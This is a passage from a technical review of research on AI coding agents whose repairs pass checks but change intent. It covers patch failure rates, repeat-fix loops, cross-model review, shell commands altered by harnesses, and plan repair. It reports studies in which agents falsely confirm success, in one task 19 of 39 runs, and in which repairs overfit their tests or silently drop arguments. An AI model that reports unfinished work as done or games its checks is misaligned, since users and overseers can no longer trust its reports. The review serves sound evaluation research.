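The objection about rival designs applies less to the 37%. Ma and colleagues kept a test of normal use only if the program passed it both before and after the developers' fix. A patch that fails such a test has broken something that already worked, whatever design its author preferred. Regression tests meet the same condition, but they caught very little in Le and colleagues' study. Ma and colleagues probably caught more because they selected tests for the affected feature and wrote more where the project had too few.

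### Why the rates differ

The main figures look alike, but they count different failures.

| Source | Patches that failed | Out of | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 32.7% | 101 Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the attack | Failed the developer's tests, for any reason |
| 1Password | About 44% | Patches that fixed the flaw and added no new one | Changed unrelated behaviour, according to model graders |
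| Shehada and colleagues | 45% | 31 patches that stopped the crash | Bore little resemblance to the developers' fix |
| Huang and colleagues | At most 73% | Opus 4.5 patches that stopped the crash | Didn't match the developers' fix in structure and logic |
| Ma and colleagues | 37% | 321 patches that stopped every version of the attack | Broke normal use |

Only the figures from 1Password and from Ma and colleagues separately measure fixes that work but remove other functionality. None of the five studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

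A high failure rate can also come entirely from incomplete fixes. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that attacks its own patches after accepting them. In 41% of its runs, its patch blocked the original attack, but the system then found another way to exploit the same flaw. Those patches were unsafe, but the result doesn't show that any of them changed what ordinary users could do.

The failure rate a study reports depends at least as much on which flaws it includes as on how it defines failure. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a repair system that competed in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. For flaws that the organisers had intended contestants to find, 1 of the system's 28 patches that passed the checks was wrong (4%), compared with 10 of 14 (71%) for flaws they hadn't intended.

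The number of checks also affects the rate, because each check removes some bad patches before anyone counts them. *SoK* (2026), a study of the same contest, ran two general-purpose agents for comparison. Manual review found faults in 20 of the 53 patches from one agent that had passed every automatic check, and in 26 of 57 from the other. Most of the contest's purpose-built systems had lower rates. The more accurate ones tried several attacks on each patch, ran the patched program on generated inputs, or had a language model review the change, but wrong patches were still common even from these systems.

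## When a second model repairs the first model's work

A silent change is plausibly more likely when a second model makes the repair. As in Vercel's shorter example, that model may not see the user's request, so it has to infer the purpose from an action that may be wrong. The harness's request for a fix also implies that there is a fault, so the model may change lines that were right. It also can't query the first model about why it wrote a line a certain way.

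No published study seems to test the whole argument, which would require having one model repair another's failing action and scoring whether the repair kept the intent. Existing experiments each cover part of it, and they mostly score repairs by running tests.

### Fixing bugs without a goal

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) tested repeated repair on 20 programming contest problems, using 40 C++ programs that people had submitted for each, some correct and some not. A model read a program, fixed any bug it found and passed the result to the next round, for up to 100 rounds. Its prompt contained only the current program and a warning that it "may or may not contain bugs", without the contest problem, an error message, any tests or a record of earlier rounds. Both models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, were small.

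The researchers ran hidden tests on the programs and counted a program as correct only if it passed all of them. They then measured two rates:

- The *repair rate*, α, is the chance that an incorrect program is correct after the next round.
- The *damage rate*, β, is the chance that a correct program is incorrect after the next round.

In one setting, Gemini started from correct programs and replaced a few lines at a time. In a typical round, it broke 29.3% of the correct programs and repaired 6.2% of the incorrect ones.

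If these rates stayed fixed, we could calculate where the process ends. Let *p* be the share of programs that are correct before a round. The share stops changing when a round repairs as many programs as it breaks:

```text
after one round:     p × (1 − β) + (1 − p) × α
no further change:   (1 − p) × α = p × β
                     p = α/(α + β) = 0.062/0.355 ≈ 17%
```

If all the programs were correct at the start, 71% would be correct after one round of fixing and 27% after five, and the share would eventually level off at about 17%. A round of fixing would help only if fewer than about 17% of the programs were correct when it began.

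The rates don't stay fixed, though, as Gemini's results in other settings show:

| Kind of edit | Starting programs | α | β | α/(α + β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few lines | Correct | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17% |
| A few lines | Incorrect | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8% |
| Whole file | Correct | 0.040 | 0.165 | 20% |
| Whole file | Incorrect | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% |

If the rates were constant, the starting programs wouldn't affect the long-run result. But for Gemini's whole-file rewrites, the formula gives 20% for correct starting programs and 58% for incorrect ones. Some programs are probably easier for a model to break or repair than others, and a program it has already rewritten may be safer from further changes. So the formula is useful for comparing the two rates, but it doesn't predict how a real loop will end.

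An agent's repair loop normally starts with an action that has failed, but a failing program often works on most inputs, so a repair can still do damage. The invoice script, for example, can handle 960 of its 1,000 invoices. Wang-Lin and colleagues count a program as either correct or incorrect, so their damage rate leaves out any harm to the working parts of a program that already fails.

### Edit cycles and the "buggy code" direction

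Many of the loops never settled on a final program. In one example, Gemini changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, explaining that the program miscalculated the length of a domain name. In the next round it described the new line as wrong and changed it back. Both explanations were plausible, and the prompt included no history to show that the second edit reversed the first.

Such cycles were much more common when the model edited a few lines than when it rewrote the whole file. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that the model can write one particular correct version in full but struggles to reach it through small changes to somebody else's version. Some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program. In a cycle of two, the user would get one or the other depending on whether the limit on rounds was odd or even.

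The researchers also looked for a cause inside Qwen. They asked it whether each program contained a bug and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for programs it confidently called bug-free from the average for those it confidently called buggy. They associate the resulting direction in the model's activation space with "buggy code".

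Adding this direction to the activations made Qwen report more bugs. When shown a correct program that prints "Hello, World!", it wrote that the program "is correct and contains a bug". Subtracting the direction stopped Qwen from editing at all, which preserved every correct program and repaired none of the incorrect ones. The direction therefore seems to reflect the model's prediction that there is a bug, whether or not the prediction is correct. Reducing it makes the model less likely to edit but no better at telling real bugs from imaginary ones.

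### Reviewers that know the requirement

Newer models that can read the requirement do much less damage than earlier evidence suggested. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that earlier models often rejected correct programs even with a precise description of the task, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. When a prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict, the models rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct.

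Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Under the original scoring, the models rejected 20.3% of the programs labeled correct. Many of those rejections were justified because the programs had real defects. Farrag checked every program labeled correct that a model had rejected under this prompt and found 39 more defective ones. For 29 of these, a model that rejected the program had named the defect. With the labels corrected, the models wrongly rejected 5.9% of correct programs, or 3.7% when the prompt asked for a verdict alone.

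Farrag also ran the proposed fixes. For buggy programs, 93.1% of the fixes passed the tests. For correct programs that a model had wrongly rejected, 28.9% of the edits failed the tests or didn't run. Together, these figures give a repair rate of about 92% and a damage rate of about 1.7% (5.9% × 28.9%).

That is far better than Gemini Flash-Lite's result without a goal, but the comparison doesn't show how much the requirement helped, because Farrag's models were also newer, his programs were short, and the benchmark's makers had planted most of the bugs. On the two strongest test sets, 85.1% of the fixes passed.

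A repairer can also receive a false report of failure. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents damage correct work when a user wrongly tells them that it is faulty. In these tasks, the agent can't reach the fact that would settle the matter and has only weaker evidence in its workspace that the work is right. A repairer whose check is too strict is in a similar position. The overly strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro would reject a good patch, and the repairer might then replace it with a worse one.

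### What a handover loses

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured how much an agent taking over a task gains from a record of the earlier agent's work. KC and Budathoki interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had another agent take over the partly edited project. The first agent always ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.6. Some successors got only the project and the original task, while others also got the first agent's full log or notes based on it.

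| Successor | Solved without a record | Solved with the full log |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% |

The full log also cut the typical number of steps by more than half. Notes saved fewer steps, and only Devstral clearly solved more tasks with them. A record of the work was especially useful when the first agent had seen a test fail and had just made its first edit in response, which is the case most like a repair. In that case, the record raised Devstral's success rate by up to 19.4 points and Qwen's by up to 12.9. Qwen was taking over from a copy of itself, so losing the history can lower the success rate even when the model stays the same.

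Every successor had the original task, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the goal is missing. A repairer without the request would have to infer the goal from the code. Wang and colleagues found in their study of false claims that agents misread code more often than requests. Of the errors about existing code, 59.0% misstated what the code did. In most errors about the requirements, the agent applied a requirement to too many or too few cases.

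A log partly substitutes for questioning the first agent, because the successor can look up what that agent tried. None of these experiments lets the successor ask a question, so they can't show how much an answer would help. Notes may also leave out important information. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests handovers in which a restriction gets weaker, for example when a summary turns an instruction to stop into a caveat, or when a plan with a deadline comes before the reason not to proceed.

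### Self-repair or repair by another model

There is also a good argument for using a second model. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models correct an error that comes from outside but miss the same error in their own output. This blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The test problems were mainly mathematical, and both models are now old.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of self-review and review by another model for code. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer had the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to return a final program, which could be the original draft. Hidden tests determined whether each version was correct.

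| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken | Correct before review | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% |

Drafts by either model fared better when Claude reviewed them than when Codex did. In this experiment, which model did the reviewing mattered much more than whether it had written the draft. Across both sets of drafts, Claude's reviews left 210 of 232 programs correct, and Codex's left 194. Models reviewing their own drafts left 204 correct, and models reviewing each other's left 200.

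Xiang and colleagues point out that this agrees with earlier work by Olausson and others, in which the largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's code. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) also found that, for small models, using a better model to repair the code helped more than using a better model to write it.

From reading individual cases, Xiang and colleagues had the impression that Codex tended to discard a draft's design when it was unsure, while Claude tended to keep the design and repair one part of it. For example, Codex replaced a working method for finding running medians with a different one that failed. They didn't measure how often each model did this. Asking the model first whether the draft needed any change might have prevented some of the damage.

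This is evidence that changing models is not dangerous in itself. But each reviewer had the full problem statement, so the handover lost very little information. Contest problems also define the right answer precisely, so hidden tests measure intent better than they would for a vague request about invoices.

Repairing a first model's work may be harder for a second model than repairing human code. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), GPT-5.2 fixed 67.7% of bugs in human-written programs but under 20% of bugs in programs written by two smaller models. When it was shown what happened when the tests ran, it fixed between 45% and 50% of the smaller models' bugs.

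### With a failing test

A failing test makes repair much more effective. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to five tries at short Python problems. After each failure, the model received the original problem, its own code and the error message. All seven improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on one benchmark and 16.0 to 30.0 on the other. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds of repair. The models fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of errors where the code ran but gave a wrong answer.

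This is a strong reply to Wang-Lin and colleagues, whose models had neither a goal nor a test. But Arimbur's loop stopped as soon as a program passed, so the number of passing programs couldn't fall, which in effect fixed the damage rate at zero. Arimbur also used the same tests to stop the loop and to judge the final program, so a repair that overfitted them would count as a success.

Private tests can reveal some of the damage. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) measured how often a model fixed or broke its programs when it revised them after feedback. It fixed 17.0% and broke 1.2% according to the public tests, compared with 10.4% and 5.0% according to the private tests. A developer who ran only the public tests would see about 14 programs fixed for every one broken, but the ratio on the private tests was about two to one.

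The stopping rule also matters. In *Feedback Over Form*, small models that had error messages but no rule for stopping early did more harm than good overall.

### Guided repair or a fresh attempt

When a repair succeeds, the test may have shown the model what to fix, or the model may simply have benefited from another try. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, separated these explanations with a placebo, as a drug trial does. Three open-weight models wrote short Python programs, 488 of which failed. For each failure that the tests could help to locate, the same model had 16 tries at each of three tasks:

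- In guided repair, software compared the lines that ran in failing and passing tests, removed the most suspicious ones and had the model fill the gap.
- In the placebo, the software removed the same number of lines from an unrelated part of the program.
- In a fresh attempt, the model wrote the whole program again from the original problem, without the failed version.

With an extended set of tests, Jha could make this comparison for 177 of the failures. Fresh attempts succeeded 10.1% of the time, guided repairs 4.4% and placebo repairs 1.1%. Fresh attempts solved 40 cases that guided repair didn't, while the reverse happened only three times. Guided repair's advantage over the placebo suggests that the location helped, but the advantage wasn't statistically clear for any single model.

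Guided repair did badly partly because, in 48.9% of tries, the model wrote back exactly the lines that the software had removed. The surrounding code had led the model to those lines once, and it often did so again. Each guided repair took about 22 tokens (pieces of text), compared with 371 for a fresh attempt, but all 16 guided tries together solved only 6.8% of the cases, fewer than a single fresh attempt did.

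Error messages may still be useful, because the tests behind this result only determined which lines to replace, whereas Arimbur's models could read the error and rewrite the whole program. One of Jha's three models, Gemma, also showed no clear difference between guided and fresh attempts, although the results for a fourth model, Mistral, strongly favoured fresh ones. Jha also cites a study of multi-agent systems by Luan and colleagues that found the opposite. Repairs based on the symptoms fixed 20.15% of failures, while rerunning the system without guidance fixed 6.90%.

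Tests could rarely guide a repair. With only the ordinary tests available to a repair loop, Jha's method worked for 44 of the 488 failures (9.0%). Another 212 programs passed all of those tests and failed only hidden ones, so a loop would have accepted them without attempting a repair.

A fresh attempt has an advantage in preserving intent because it starts from the request and can't inherit a mistake in the first model's code. If the first agent counted the 30 days from the wrong date, a model that only patches the script may leave that error in place. But the harness has to keep the original request, and starting over is dangerous if the first script has already sent half the emails.

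### Building on agent-written code

Once a repair passes its check, it becomes part of the program that later agents have to build on. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, studied this with a method called CodeThread. They removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had an agent write new ones, which they kept only if they passed the tests for existing behaviour. The agent then had to complete a further task, once starting from its own version and once from the developers'.

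Success rates were lower with the agent's code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was GLM 4.7's, from 45.2% to 32.0% (13.1 points before rounding). GPT-5, however, did slightly better with its own code on two benchmarks.

Whether the agent had changed how the program validates input or handles errors was a better clue to the gap than common measures of the length or complexity of the agent's starting code, which didn't explain it. When only one of the two versions led to success, the odds that it was the developers' version were 1.83 times as high if the agent had made such a change. In a typical case, the developers' code raised an error when a value was missing, while the agent's code returned an empty default. The agent's change had passed the existing tests, and it is the same kind of silent change as dating an undated invoice to 1970.

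But the link is modest. When Patel and colleagues had a language model examine the failures, it traced only about a fifth of them to the changed validation or error handling.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built SWE-Maintain to follow agents over a longer sequence of work, and describe it in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* It has 100 sequences of three tasks in real Python projects. Each agent attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own, always in a new session with no memory. Success rates were on average 5.6 percentage points lower when agents started from their own changes. When the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points, with 33.6% success from the developers' changes and 19.6% from the agents' own.

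In 68% of the later tasks, the agent's own earlier code already failed a test from a previous task before the agent began. In 38% of those cases, the code ran but behaved incorrectly, so about a quarter of all the later tasks began with a fault that raised no obvious error. In one project, an agent had mishandled how a file splits into lines. It solved the next task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty logic and failed.

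When the inherited code failed earlier tests, only 1.9% of the later tasks ended with every test passing. The agent couldn't see the hidden tests and its instructions didn't mention the earlier failures, so this figure doesn't measure how often attempted repairs succeed. But it does show that a silent error is likely to stay in a program unless someone looks for it.

The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the next task was not already solved. In these cases, the agents did 2.7 points better with their own code, with a margin of error from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. *Everything but the Software* (2026) points out that these cases were selected, not repaired at random, so they can't show how much fixing the inherited failures would help.

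This result may be compatible with CodeThread's, even though the agents' code there passed its tests and still caused trouble. Counting only success on the new task, and not the earlier tests, agents in SWE-Maintain did 1.1 points worse with their own passing code, and the margin of error allows for a loss of up to 3.8 points. CodeThread's average loss on bug fixes was about 4 points, just outside that range, and it was larger for other kinds of task. The two studies also used different models and tests, and tests that check how a project handles bad input would catch more of the changes that Patel and colleagues describe.

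## Tool calls that are changed before they run

The software between a model and the program it calls can turn a correct command into a wrong one before it runs. If the altered command fails, the agent gets an error about text it never wrote and may try to repair a command that was already correct. If the altered command runs without an error, the agent often has no reason to check whether it was changed.

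### The route from the model to the program

Suppose an agent has edited the invoice script to skip invoices without a due date. It wants to save this version with Git, a program that keeps a history of files, under the message `Skip "no date" invoices`. It writes this command for PowerShell, a Windows shell (a program that reads commands and runs them):

```powershell
git commit -m 'Skip "no date" invoices'
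```

The single quotes mark where the message begins and ends, and the double quotes are part of the message. The command is correct, but several programs read and repackage it before it reaches Git. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this route into five steps, called hops.

| Hop | What happens there | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool serialisation | The harness packs the command into a structured record and unpacks it | A quotation mark inside the command may end a field early |
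| Host wrapper | The harness puts the command inside a longer one that starts the shell | The command may lose quotation marks or backslashes, or its end |
| Shell parse | The shell reads the command | One Windows shell, `cmd.exe`, stops at the first line break |
| Process interface | The shell hands the arguments to the program | An argument may lose its quotation marks or split in two |
| Target parser | The program reads its arguments | The program may give a special character another meaning |

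Most hops treat quotation marks and backslashes as punctuation, and each has its own rules. Some harnesses, such as the coding tool Aider, start PowerShell by adding the agent's text to the end of another command:

```text
powershell.exe -Command git commit -m 'Skip "no date" invoices'
```

When `powershell.exe` reads this line, it treats the double quotes as delimiters and removes them, but at this stage it leaves the single quotes in place. PowerShell then runs `git commit -m 'Skip no date invoices'`, and Git saves the message without the double quotes and reports success.

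Fixing only this hop would expose a second fault. PowerShell 5.1, which comes with Windows, puts double quotes around an argument that contains spaces but doesn't escape the double quotes already inside it. Git would receive `"Skip "no date" invoices"`, where the second quotation mark closes the first. It would read `Skip no` as the message and `date invoices` as a file to commit, then stop because that file doesn't exist.

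Backslashes cause similar trouble in Git Bash, a Windows version of the Bash shell that Claude Code can use. Suppose the agent writes a JSON settings file that contains the folder `"C:\\new"`. This is correct, because two backslashes stand for one in JSON. But Git Bash can reduce the pair to a single backslash, leaving `"C:\new"`, and `\n` means a line break in JSON. The command that writes the file succeeds, and the mistake only appears when another program looks for the folder.

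### How often it happens

To count altered calls, Yang and colleagues compared each executed action with the literal call that the model emitted, which is the narrowest of the three senses of intent. They named a match between the two *intent-execution correspondence*. This standard separates errors introduced along the route from errors made by the model. If a model picks the wrong date column and the shell delivers its command exactly, the command counts as a match, even though the customers still get the wrong emails.

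The researchers took 47,828 shell calls from 261 sessions in which six developers at one company used Claude Code and Codex on Windows. Rerunning the commands would have been unsafe, so they kept each harness's way of starting a shell but replaced the program that would normally receive the command with one that only reported what it received. They compared each command as sent with the text that arrived, using the original program's own parser because commands that look different can mean the same thing.

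Across all the sessions and both shells, Yang and colleagues found 1,199 altered calls, about 2.5% of the total. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 902 of the 7,491 calls (12.0%) that contained a pair of backslashes, an embedded block of text such as code, or at least 1,000 characters. It altered none of the simpler Bash calls. Among Bash calls with a pair of backslashes, the rate was 67.0%.

In 663 cases, Git Bash merged backslashes and the call then ran. In 535 of these (80.7%), the result contained no error flag and no message about parsing or quotation marks. The researchers didn't measure how much harm these wrong actions did, and some may have been trivial. The wrapper cut 11 calls short before they ran, and all 11 failed with an error.

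These figures are for Windows. On Linux, harnesses usually pass the whole command to Bash as one argument. The command arrived intact in all 4,012 calls by nine developers and in another 161,214 Codex calls from outside the main study. The exceptions were harnesses that process the command first. Terminus-2, for example, types it into an interactive Bash session, where a tab can trigger autocompletion and an exclamation mark can refer to an earlier command. In public test runs of Terminus-2 and a related harness, 245 batches of keystrokes contained one of these characters in a risky position, and 186 of those batches changed.

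Linux commands can also change when they pass through a second shell, as with `ssh`, which runs commands on another machine. Suppose a model writes `echo 'Total: $50' > note.txt`, and the harness puts it inside double quotes for `ssh`. The local shell treats `$5` as a variable, which is normally empty, so the remote file contains "Total: 0".

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *QuoteBench* on 56 tasks with difficult text. They ran each model's reply as written, then again through one additional shell. The extra shell lowered the success rates of eight model configurations by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. Between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failing runs ended with exit code 0, so a loop that only checks for errors would have accepted them. Escaping the reply correctly (marking its special characters as ordinary text) or running it from a temporary file eliminated the entire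 loss.

Users encounter these faults in practice. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 255 bugs in four agent projects. Each bug appeared only when a model produced a particular kind of output. In one case, Gemini CLI passed a commit message containing backticks through the shell, which treated the text between them as a command and dropped it from the message. Silent errors were the largest group, with 108 of the 255 bugs.

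### The commit-message task

Yang and colleagues also tested 13 models on a task like the invented example above. Each model had to commit a change in Git with a message containing quotation marks. It had one tool for writing files and another for running commands, and could take up to six steps. The harness appended each command to a PowerShell command, as Aider does. Each model tried the task three times, for 39 runs.

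All 13 models wrote a correct `git commit` command, but Git stored the intended message in only 1 of the 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent reported that it had finished although the message was wrong or missing, which the researchers call a *false confirmation*. The other 19 runs failed without such a report.

An agent could catch the mistake by reading the saved message back, but if it sends the same command again, the harness removes the quotation marks again. Writing the message to a file and having Git read it from there would work better, because the command would then contain no quotation marks.

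In the study's other tests, agents also reported success in 665 of 949 failed runs (70.1%) on tasks designed to trigger these faults.

### Repairing a command that was right

An altered command that fails can mislead the agent about what to fix. In another of the study's tasks, the agent had to repair a program and run a test file named `test_app (v2) & more.py`. The same 13 models put the name in quotation marks, as PowerShell requires. Launching the command removed the quotation marks, and PowerShell returned an error that an ampersand was not allowed there, although it was valid in the command the agent wrote. Every first command failed, and the runs took between two and seven steps.

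The developers' own sessions contained 426 calls that failed because Bash or Python couldn't parse the text. In 306 of these, the agent had written valid text and the route had altered it. Another 84 were the model's mistakes, and the remaining 36 failed in another program that the command had started. The agents recovered from 162 of the 306 by retrying, gave up on 30 after retrying, and didn't retry the other 114.

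Retrying can also make the agent change what it was trying to do. Yang and colleagues tested series of calls in which each call used results from earlier ones. When a space split a value in two, models sometimes rewrote the command without the second part. Suppose an agent looks up invoices for "Anna Berg", and the tool rejects `Berg` as an unexpected argument. If the agent removes `Berg`, the command runs, but it now looks up invoices for every customer called Anna.

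Someone who reads only the agent's log will tend to blame the model, because the log shows the command the agent sent, not the one that arrived. Yang and colleagues asked a language model to judge the causes of 102 failures, and it attributed 97 to the agent's model. Human annotators, whose judgments were checked against execution evidence in some cases, traced 56 of the 102 to the route.

### INTACT

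The researchers' remedy, a program called INTACT, sends the command through a channel that the faulty hop doesn't interpret, because adding more quotation marks or backslashes often just moves the problem to the next hop. For Claude Code's Bash tool, INTACT saves the command to a file and has the shell run that file. For the PowerShell launch in the commit task, it encodes the whole script, which leaves no quotation marks for the first hop to remove. It also escapes the quotation marks inside each argument so that Git reads them as text.

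Some commands can't be sent safely through any channel. For example, no form of a multi-line command gets through `cmd.exe` unchanged, so INTACT refuses to run it and reports to the agent what didn't run and why. The refusal uses up one of the agent's steps, but it prevents a different command from running instead.

To test INTACT, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of tasks that differed in a single piece of text, which triggered a fault in one version but not in the other. They called a pair lost if the agent passed the harmless version and failed the other. They then replayed the agent's recorded actions with the route repaired. Of 173 lost pairs in which a call had changed, 137 (79.2%) now passed. None of the 187 lost pairs without a changed call passed, which is good evidence that INTACT repairs the route and doesn't just make the tasks easier.

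Of the 36 pairs that INTACT didn't recover, 22 failed at an action that had arrived unchanged, 12 failed because a misleading error had already led the agent to give up, and two used commands that the method couldn't handle. On the PowerShell launch with two faulty hops, INTACT recovered 69 pairs. Repairing only the first hop recovered 31 of these, and repairing only the second recovered none.

Telling the agent about the fault was not a substitute for repairing the route. When the researchers showed it both the text it had sent and the text that had arrived, its results on the series of calls did not improve significantly. More tries helped somewhat. On the launch with two faults, three models together passed 26 of 201 tasks on the first try, and 50 when they had up to ten tries and a reliable signal of whether each had worked. With INTACT, they passed 127 on the first try.

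### Wrong results that look normal

A tool can also return a wrong result for a command that arrived intact. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents notice. Six models worked through 24 tasks with simulated tools, such as a file system and a travel-booking service. In most runs, Kraishan planted one fault. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected an argument's name. In the fourth kind, the tool returned a wrong value in the usual format, such as a number 20% to 60% away from the correct one or a list with an item missing.

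The agents treated 91.3% of the announced errors as a problem, compared with 58.8% of the wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable runs in which the tool had worked correctly, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a fault. A language model judged whether the agent had noticed, based on what the agent wrote next. Its judgments matched a human's on 85.9% of a sample.

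This is a serious problem for any repair that replaces an error with a default value. An agent will probably notice if the invoice script stops at a missing due date. But if a repair fills in 1970 as the due date, the script produces an ordinary-looking list of late customers, and the agent has much less evidence that anything is wrong.

Telling two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result made no clear difference in Kraishan's test. They detected 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Models that reasoned at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than related models that didn't, although they changed their next action more often. The models in this study were not the strongest of 2026, and newer ones may notice more.

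### Repairing malformed arguments

Harnesses also change calls on purpose, to fit the format a tool requires. Some of these corrections involve little guesswork. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes fixed rules that change an argument's name from `expression` to `math_expression`, convert a value to the right type, or remove an extra layer of wrapping from data. Better prompts alone raised accuracy on a benchmark of tool calls by 5.8 points, and adding these rules brought the gain to 14.2 points.

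Other corrections involve a guess. Terminus-2 expects each command inside a JSON record, and a model broke the record by writing C code with unescaped quotation marks. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an added repair step that looks for the quotation mark followed by the next expected part of the record and treats all earlier ones as part of the command. This rule is sensible, but it could cut a command short if the code contained the same sequence. The paper reports no success rate for the repair.

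Dropping arguments the tool doesn't recognise is riskier. The system in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) does this, and a call can run once it fits the tool's format. Suppose a reminder tool has an optional argument `min_days_late`, and the agent writes `days_late: 30` instead. Removing `days_late` makes the call valid, but the tool might then email every customer with an unpaid invoice.

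A harness can also fill a gap with an empty value. In another of the bugs that Chen and colleagues collected from agent projects, a model left out the name of the coworker it wanted to ask. The harness passed Python's `None` instead, and the tool crashed with an error about `None` rather than the missing name. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a limit on output length cut off a long call, and the tool received an empty command. The model got feedback about the empty command but not the limit, so it repeated the same call for about 16 turns.

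The best measurement of such repairs compares them with a known correct call. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) changed the tools' descriptions and argument names and added similar tools as distractors. When a model's call didn't fit the new format, the system showed the model the conversation, the faulty call and the specific errors, and asked for a corrected call. The paper used the benchmark's correct call to represent intent, which is a stricter standard than whether the tool accepts the arguments.

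With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, the system recovered 19 of 22 calls that had been correct before the changes on one benchmark, and 33 of 45 on another. Simply asking the model again helped very little. The researchers saw no correct call become wrong, but the system only repairs calls that fail the format check, and correct calls seldom fail it. A more informative measure is the share of attempted repairs that produced a correct call, which was 29 of 48 on the first benchmark and 45 of 64 on the second. The other calls either still failed the format check or passed it with the wrong content, and only the second kind would be silent errors. The scoring was strict, so some calls counted as wrong may have had only harmless differences in wording.

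The repair prompt tells the model to infer every required field from the conversation, even if the faulty call was empty. This works on a benchmark where the conversation contains the answer, but not for an invoice with no recorded due date. The system also can't repair calls that fit the format but contain the wrong values. On the first benchmark, 22 of the 85 wrong calls were of this kind and never reached the repair step.

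### What StateMirror's repair rate measures

A call can have the right format and still refer to something that doesn't exist. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks for such mistakes before a coding agent's command runs. The program extracts the files, software modules and names that the command depends on and checks whether they exist. If a necessary one is missing, the program blocks the command and reports the missing item to the agent, which then writes a new command.

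The paper reports a repair rate of 97.8% in live use, meaning that in 45 of 46 cases the agent's first replacement no longer had the mismatch and ran without an error. The rate doesn't measure whether the replacement did what the agent originally intended. If an agent tries to open last month's invoices using a file name that doesn't exist, and then opens the file from the month before that, the new command would count as repaired.

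In a separate test, Shan and colleagues gave agents 100 faulty calls with StateMirror's warnings, and the agents repaired 95. In four of the five failures, the agent replaced a missing name with a similar one that the software package didn't contain either. If one of those guesses had existed, it would have counted as a repair even if it wasn't the function the agent needed.

StateMirror's benefit is easier to judge from the results for whole tasks. On 79 tasks in which it had found a mismatch, 84.6% of the first replacement commands cleared the warning and ran. Blocking the faulty commands reduced the agent's working time by 15.8%, but the agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way.

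## Repaired plans, database queries and formal statements

A program can check whether a plan is feasible, a query runs or a mathematical statement compiles, but none of these checks shows whether a repair kept the meaning. Checking that requires comparing the repaired version with the user's request, the right answer or the original theorem.

### Repairing a plan or starting again

When a step of a plan fails, an agent can repair the plan, keeping the steps that still work, or *replan*, building a new plan from the current situation. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) argued that the new plan should stay close to the old one. Its repair method kept more of the old plan than replanning did and could find the new one more efficiently. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reports that in one set of the 2006 paper's test problems, repair changed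 8.9% of the actions in the plan's first step, while replanning changed 66.0%.

Plan stability counts the actions that are missing from the new plan and the ones that are extra. Suppose the invoice agent has this plan:

1. Export the unpaid invoices.
2. Look up the missing due dates in the order archive.
3. List the customers who are more than 30 days late.
4. Email everyone on the list.
5. Record each reminder in the accounts.

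The archive is offline, so step 2 fails. The table compares four new plans.

| New plan | Missing | Extra | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Late customers with undated invoices get no reminder |
| Look up the dates in the signed contracts | 1 | 1 | 2 | Every late customer gets a reminder |
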